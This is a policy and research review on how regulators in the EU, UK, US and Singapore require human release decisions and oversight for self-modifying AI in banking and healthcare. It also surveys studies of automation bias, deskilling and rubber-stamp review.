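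A trading algorithm gets feedback much faster than a credit agent. It may complete thousands of trades in a morning, so a firm could collect enough results to compare two versions in a day. But it can also lose money much faster, as Knight Capital's did in 2012, so the firm has more reason to run the comparison in a simulation. Even a good simulation based on old price data cannot show how other traders would react to a new strategy.

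In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has applied principles for model risk since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate capital. It expects independent validation to provide continuing effective challenge, and whoever approves a model to ensure that staff act on the validators' findings. Its principles do not exclude AI. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if they do not count as models. A bank under these principles would therefore find it harder than a US bank to leave a self-editing compliance rule out of its procedure.

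In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines specifically for AI that would cover generative AI and agents in all kinds of financial institution. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI, rank each use by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and apply controls throughout the system's life, including when it changes. This procedure closely resembles model risk management. The proposal shows that a regulator can extend it to agents in general terms, though firms would still have to work out how to validate a system that changes faster than its results arrive.

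### Whether the US exclusion leaves a gap

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The criticism has become more important because banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions", according to an OCC report described in Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026). The OCC also noted that the industry was still working out how to validate these systems.

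Others think the agencies were right to wait. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that the agencies left these systems out because the technology is changing too quickly for a fixed framework, not because banks can use them without controls. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI operates safely. The OCC's November framework supports this view, since it applies existing risk categories to agents and the OCC plans to update it regularly.

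There is also evidence that detailed guidance can do harm even when it is not binding. In 2026, US agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on banks' outside suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports the agencies' view that banks often read the older text as a set of requirements, and that some applied the same heavy oversight to every supplier regardless of risk. Detailed guidance on AI agents could easily have the same effect, and a test designed for the agents of early 2026 might already be a poor one.

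This is a good argument against prescribing particular tests or accuracy levels, but a weaker one against guidance on how a bank should handle change. EU trading rules require testing and a named person's authorisation before a substantial update, and they have not become outdated since 2018 because this requirement does not depend on how the algorithm works. US regulators could similarly ask banks to compare each version of an agent with the last validated one, and to hold material changes until someone independent has reviewed them.

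Including agents in the April guidance would not have achieved this by itself, because the guidance is non-binding and its flexible timing would have let a bank decide that weekly edits needed no new validation. The more serious gap is that neither the guidance nor the OCC's framework defines what counts as a material change when the system makes the change itself. A careful bank can define this in its own policy, but a bank that wants the savings from a fast-changing agent has a reason to set the threshold high, and an examiner would have no agreed standard for challenging it.

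## What the law requires of the human decision

Some laws require a human to make the final pass or fail decision, but many do not. A law may require that a person decide whether a system can be released, decide each case, or only have the power to step in.

| Rule | What it concerns | Must a person decide? | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU device law | Release of most medical software | Yes, at a notified body | In force |
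| EU AI Act, credit scoring | Release | Yes, but the provider can choose its own signatory | Applies from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Power to intervene | No, but somebody must be able to | Applies from December 2027 (credit) or August 2028 (devices) |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Single cases | Sometimes | In force; the Commission has proposed changes |
| California insurance law | Single cases (denials of treatment) | Yes | In force since January 2025 |
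| US credit law | Single cases (reasons for a refusal) | No | In force |
| FDA authorisation of eye-screening software | Single cases | No | On the market since 2018 |
| Utah's prescription pilots | Single cases | At first, then only for a sample | Temporary |

Even when the law requires a person to make the decision, their knowledge of the system may be out of date if it has changed itself since they were trained to use it.

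### Who signs for a release in the EU

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system signs a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and takes legal responsibility for that declaration. Medicine and finance differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company must agree before the provider signs.

A notified body must certify most medical software. Khan and Saeed explain that the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa by default. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require a notified body's certificate, and this requirement also makes AI software in these classes high-risk under the AI Act.

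The MDR comes close to requiring a human release decision. A notified body's own employees must make the final decision on a certificate, and the final reviewer can't be someone who carried out the assessment. The manufacturer must also have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, who ensures that staff check devices properly before release.

For credit scoring, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documents, and checks that the system's design and monitoring match them. The declaration must give the signer's name and job title, but the Act does not require the signer to be independent of the developers, so the head of the team that built the system could sign.

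The declaration covers the system the provider assessed. The provider can repeat the assessment after a substantial modification only if it knows the system has changed.

### Article 14 and the power to intervene

Article 14 of the AI Act governs human oversight while a high-risk system is in use. It does not require a person to make or confirm each decision. The provider must instead design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

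- understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated outputs, which is called automation bias;
- interpret its outputs correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output; and
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The Act requires human confirmation of each case in only one area, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The lawmakers could also have required a human decision in every case for credit scores or medical devices, but chose not to.

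The organisation that uses a system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A credit analyst who can see a score but isn't allowed to overrule it would not meet this requirement, though an analyst who watches thousands of automatic approvals might, if they can reverse any of them or stop the system.

Self-modification mainly threatens overseers' understanding of the system. Suppose a clinic trains its nurses in January to watch for a triage program's tendency to underrate chest pain in women. By June, the program has rewritten its rules and now underrates stomach pain in older patients instead. The nurses can still stop the program, but they don't know to look for the new error.

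The provider's instructions must describe any changes the provider had planned at the time of the original assessment, so a clinic can train its nurses on them in advance. If the program changes itself in a way the provider didn't plan, somebody has to find out what the change does and tell the nurses before they rely on the new version. Otherwise, the clinic can hardly claim that the nurses understand the system's limits.

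### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to individual decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

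The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. A bank relying on one of these exceptions might therefore involve an employee only after an applicant complains. The rules for health data are stricter and generally require either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

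The EU's Court of Justice widened the meaning of "decision" in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the applicant might have been unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the bank might not know and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

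The judgment suggests that a human signature on each refusal may not be enough to avoid Article 22. If loan officers almost always follow the score, the score may count as the decision.

A second judgment, in February 2025, matters more for systems that change. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

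If a scoring system rewrites its rules every week, an explanation based on the current rules could be false for someone it refused last month. The company would need to keep the old version and be able to run it. An employee reviewing a complaint would also need that version, since the current rules might approve an applicant whom the old ones refused.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would also make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law.

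The United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant decisions to be fully automated if the organisation provides safeguards, including human intervention on request. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so having a person approve every decision without looking would not make it a human one.

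### Denials of treatment and refusals of credit in the United States

A California law, SB 1120, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

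Insurers can still use AI to sort requests or summarise records, and they have more freedom to automate approvals. The law also requires them to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically, but does not specify how often.

In principle, this rule works well for software that changes, because the doctor has to judge the patient's case and not the program. But a change could still mislead her. If a new version stopped including old hospital admissions in its summaries, she might deny a treatment without knowing that a cheaper one had already failed. To meet her legal duty, she would need the original records and enough time to read them.

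US credit law does not require a human to take part in the decision to refuse a loan. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses the loan, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. Businesses with revenue above $1 million have weaker rights and must request the reasons in writing.

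The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it actually considered. Regulation B includes a sample form with common reasons, but if the real reason is not listed, the lender does not comply by ticking the closest one.

This causes problems when a system changes after someone has written the template. Suppose a lender's software gives "insufficient income" as the reason for every low score, and its credit agent then rewrites its own rule to give more weight to how often applicants have moved house. Someone refused mainly because of frequent moves would get a letter giving insufficient income as the reason. The letter would break the law, but a loan officer who read it would probably see nothing wrong. The lender would have to derive the reasons from the version that made the decision, and check the template before each new version took effect.

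### Diagnoses without a clinician's reading

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The program recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs.

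The FDA relied on a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. The FDA has since authorised other programs for the same purpose, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. In the EU, Oxipit's ChestLink received a CE mark in 2022 for reporting on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

As these products show, a human does not have to decide every medical case. A patient who gets a false negative from LumineticsCore may go home for a year without any clinician having looked at the photographs. The FDA's release decision is therefore more important here than for Synapse, where a radiologist reads every scan. If LumineticsCore rewrote its own logic, patients could receive results without anyone having judged the photographs or the version that analyzed them.

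### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting software renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows software from Doctronic, a telehealth company, to authorise 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of listed drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The software can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, which are drugs with a recognised risk of abuse. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

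A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors were to review every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they were to review every renewal afterwards. They would then review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later changed the first threshold to 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state must also approve a group's move to the second phase.

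TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. If the software had acted alone, about six of every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that a doctor wanted to investigate further. According to slides from the State of Utah, the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

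These figures are encouraging, but the doctors based their reviews on information the software had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask an important question.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, warning that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years without a proper assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. Doctronic's initial term ran until October 2026, and the pilot needed a new decision from the state to continue after that.

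In October 2026, Utah approved three more healthcare pilots, including one that lets software from Nolla Health write first-time prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A doctor must review the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). To move to the next phase, the software must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that it should have stopped, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

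Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA not intervening, and its position could change.

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, includes regular updates to the AI's safety settings and "feedback loops" that bring clinical outcomes into its training. But the phases are measured in patients or prescriptions, not software versions, and the agreement does not require the software to return to the first phase after an update. Doctronic needs written permission to change the procedures in its proposal, but a retrained model could follow the same procedures and make different decisions.

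Suppose Doctronic retrained the model after a group of drugs had reached the third phase. Doctors would review only 5–10% of the new version's renewals, after the software had sent them. The reviews that had justified this lighter oversight would all have been of an older version. TechTarget reports a similar concern from Michelle Mello of Stanford, that vendors may be able to make major changes to a tool with less scrutiny once it is in use. The state could fix this by requiring a new round of advance review after any change that might affect renewals.

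### Who is responsible for a change that no person wrote

Software can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so responsibility for its changes has to fall on a person or an organisation. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another company can take over the provider's duties by putting its own name on a system, substantially modifying it, or changing its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a system modifies itself, no other company has done any of these things, so the most natural reading is that the original provider keeps its duties. The deployer must still follow the instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk.

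This arrangement is weaker when a company builds a medical tool on somebody else's language model. Khan and Saeed point out that the company takes on the full duties of a provider but may have no practical way to make a foreign supplier hand over the necessary documents. They recommend making those documents a condition of the purchase.

In the UK, regulators can also hold individual bank executives responsible. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager if they prove that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. They can do so even if the manager did not write the change or know about it.

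A manager who let a credit agent edit its own rules without a log or an independent check would have a weak defence, but a much stronger one if they had required both and acted on warnings. It is less clear how often the manager would need to review the agent's changes. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers for harm caused by AI.

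For injured patients, the most important change is the EU's new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. Liability is strict, so a patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so it will often continue long after the sale.

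Suppose a hospital buys a self-modifying program in 2027 to calculate insulin doses. In 2028, the program changes one of its own rules and a patient receives an overdose. If the manufacturer still controlled the software, it could not avoid liability merely by showing that the original version was safe. The directive's recitals, which guide courts but don't create rules, state that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes.

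Proving a defect in such a program could still be hard. A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the type of harm the patient suffered. The recitals give missing logging functions as an example, so manufacturers have another reason to record every change.

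The directive gives much less protection to people who use financial services. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination by themselves. An applicant wrongly refused credit by a self-modified rule would have to rely on data protection, consumer credit or discrimination law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

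### The reviewer who takes the blame

One objection to all these duties is that human reviewers may be blamed for failures they could not have prevented. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, called this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that lawmakers require people to oversee AI without making sure that those people can do it.

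His main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Htin argues that people naturally stop paying attention when they monitor a system that is nearly always right, and that the driver's distraction was therefore partly a failure of the system's design.

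He also describes a problem with medical software that finds patterns no human can see. If a hospital buys a program because it detects tumours that radiologists can't, it makes little sense to ask a radiologist to verify its findings by looking at the same scan.

Utah's pilots raise a similar problem. Every prescription carries a licensed clinician's name, but in the later phases that clinician may never see it. The state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the clinician solely for this reason. Patients can still sue, however, and Holland & Knight notes that the three newer agreements do not protect clinicians from liability. Companies must have insurance, or set aside their own funds, to cover harm caused by the AI.

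Self-modification strengthens the objection because the system can start making a new kind of error without anyone telling the reviewer. A court or employer looking back at the case might not distinguish an error she missed for that reason from one she missed because she was tired or careless.

This is a good argument against nominal oversight, but not against human oversight in general. Htin wants to keep human oversight and move more of the responsibility to the organisations behind the system. Deployers would have to give reviewers a workable role and train them on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that they had followed recognised safety standards. Both would have to monitor the system after release.

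He bases this on the Learned Hand formula, which US courts often use to decide whether somebody was negligent. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose retraining a hospital's reviewers costs $5,000, and their outdated knowledge creates a 1% chance of a $1 million injury that retraining would prevent. The expected loss is $10,000, so the hospital would be negligent if it didn't retrain them. The formula also shows why a duty of care can't be settled once for a system that changes, because each change can alter P.

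Htin prefers negligence to strict liability partly because AI systems change after release, and negligence can impose a continuing duty to monitor them. The EU directive weakens this argument because it also applies strict liability to changes after sale. It also partly addresses the objection about blame, since a manufacturer's liability to an injured patient is not reduced when someone else, such as a careless doctor, contributed to the harm. The manufacturer may still try to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital, so the reviewer's training still matters. A hospital that let its system change without telling the reviewer would weaken both her defence and its own.

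## How well people review AI decisions and changes

A hospital that asks a doctor to check an AI system relies on her to notice when the system is wrong. Researchers have often tested how well people notice errors in an AI system's decisions on single cases, but they have done much less work on how well people review changes to a system.

Reviews can fail because of automation bias, deskilling or nominal approval. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might see nothing suspicious in a scan but still report a tumour because a program marked one. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability after relying on automation. If the program broke down for a day, the same radiologist might find fewer tumours than she used to without it. Nominal approval means signing off a decision without examining it, such as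 approving 200 reports without opening the scans.

The remedies differ too. Warnings about the program's errors might reduce automation bias, but they wouldn't help a reviewer who has two seconds for each case. More time would help her, but it wouldn't immediately bring back a skill she had lost.

### Wrong suggestions about scans

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

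A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, looked at false alarms. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI marks.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, AI false alarm |
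|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but only the brain-scan study found a group that false alarms did not sway. That group's result covers 30 readings, so it is weak evidence that false alarms don't sway experts. The mammography figures probably overstate the problem in practice, because the suggestions in the main set were wrong 30% of the time, far more often than those of a product in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

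An AI system can also mislead people by failing to mark a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result raises concern about products like Synapse, which depend on the radiologist to find what they miss.

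People may be misled about as easily by other people as by machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. A hospital that replaced the AI with a second doctor would therefore still have to deal with the effects of bad advice.

### Wrong advice from language models

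A radiologist can check an AI's mark on a scan by looking at that spot. A language model's diagnosis is harder to check, because a doctor has to repeat much of the reasoning.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

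The doctors with error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. That group's averages include three cases with sound advice, so the effect on the other three was probably larger. The gap appeared even though only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

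The trial shows that flawed AI advice could still mislead these doctors after the course. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also cannot show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done without AI.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a traffic-light colour. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

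This is encouraging, but the trial tested both cues together, so either one might have produced most of the benefit. The traffic light also moves part of the review from the doctor to three more AI systems, and it would be less useful if they all made the same mistake. The benchmark figure would be out of date as soon as the model changed.

Some doctors do resist bad advice. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin diseases in which clinicians were more likely than non-experts to recognise the AI's mistakes. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, apparently about the same study, reports that wrong AI answers with fluent explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, while doctors' accuracy held steady. The results may differ from the Pakistani trial's because a doctor can check an explanation of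 a rash against the photograph, while a written case gives her much less to check against.

Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. Human review is less valuable when reviewers cannot tell good advice from bad.

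### Working without the AI

Most evidence on deskilling comes from one study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

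The researchers did not randomly assign anyone, so other changes could explain the fall in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, and that busier doctors may have found less. Detection fell at every centre, but by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist. The study also does not show whether the effect lasts.

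Even so, a hospital with a self-modifying system should take the possibility seriously. Its main protection against a bad change is to stop the system, which would leave its doctors working without it for a time. If they had become worse at doing so, stopping the system would be less safe than the hospital had assumed. The hospital could check by occasionally measuring how well they work unaided, which Sánchez suggests as a possible safety indicator.

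### Lending decisions

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment with about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made lending or hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

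In a study described by the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, professionals were as likely to follow a biased AI system as a fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but participants' own biases still influenced them.

Automation bias is probably not the main explanation. In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. They were independent enough to reject recommendations but did not reject discriminatory ones more often than others. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness, and the European Commission concludes that staff need guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment measured discrimination, so it does not show whether the professionals could have spotted an applicant who was unlikely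 to repay.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a pilot study on loans between private individuals, found that participants followed an AI system's correct recommendations significantly more often than its incorrect ones. When the system also showed the outcomes it predicted, participants tended to become worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Their decisions were still about as good overall, because relying too much on a system does little harm when it is usually right. These results are preliminary, but a bank could not assume from them that giving a reviewer more information would improve the review.

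### The Cigna allegation

The most prominent allegation of nominal approval in healthcare concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx software checked whether each treatment matched a diagnosis Cigna accepted for it and sent mismatches to a doctor. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that reviewers could deny 50 claims at a time. Patients in California sued the company later that year.

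Cigna disputed this account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology that did not use AI and that it sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures. Cigna also said that PxDx did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment.

If the figures are right, the doctors could not have read patients' files. Cigna might reply that a mismatch between two codes leaves little to read, but then the doctor's signature adds no medical judgement, and the real decision is which diagnoses go on the list. If software could edit such a list by itself, doctors working at this speed would be very unlikely to notice the changes.

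### The MASAI screening trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the program determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

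The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026), covered interval cancers. Screening does not find these cancers, and doctors diagnose them before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines the paper's results with the detection rates from an earlier analysis, as Sánchez reports them.

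| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to conclude that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. The trial did not test whether fewer women died of breast cancer, or whether radiologists found more cancers that would never have caused harm.

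The results of MASAI and the 2023 mammography experiment are compatible. Radiologists may follow every wrong suggestion they see and still do better overall if wrong suggestions are rare. MASAI's Swedish protocol also directed most of the radiologists' attention to the mammograms that needed it most. MASAI is a good reason to think that, for reviewers in general, the design of the work matters as much as vigilance. But it tested one AI system in one country's screening programme under fixed rules, so it provides little evidence about a program that rewrites its own criteria for a second reading.

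### Reviewing changes to software

There is much less evidence on how well people review changes. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software development, where a colleague normally reviews a programmer's proposed change before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output using AI. It analysed 196,212 changes proposed by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

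| Share of proposed changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share approved without a written comment rose from about 56% to 69%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have moved towards approving changes without properly checking them, although those who left no comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing to criticise. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

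Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a new feature. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but such measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unusually generous AI budgets and a public target for output, so its reviewers may have been under more pressure than those elsewhere.

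Software review is only a proxy for reviewing a self-modifying system. A developer had asked for each of these changes and could explain its purpose to the reviewer. The company sells customer support software, where a bad change is likely to cause complaints quickly. A clinical agent's bad rule might harm a few patients with a rare disease and go undetected for months. The reviewers were also not formally deciding whether to release a high-risk system. A hospital would probably take more care over each change, but it would have fewer people who could judge both the code and the medicine.

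The study is relevant to hospitals and banks mainly as evidence about reviewers' capacity. The company had more changes than its reviewers could read, and its measure of success didn't account for how carefully anyone read them, though it never decided that human review was unimportant.

### Does human oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known case against relying on human reviewers in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued as follows:

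1. Policies that require human oversight assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. The requirement therefore gives little protection, but it makes a flawed or controversial algorithm look safe enough to use.
4. It also lets the agencies and companies behind the algorithm shift responsibility to the person who operates it.

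On this view, a weak review can be worse than none, because the promise of a reviewer can lead an agency to adopt an algorithm it might otherwise have rejected. Green would keep people involved in decisions, but he wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in advance, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to let the public examine that justification. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, agrees that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

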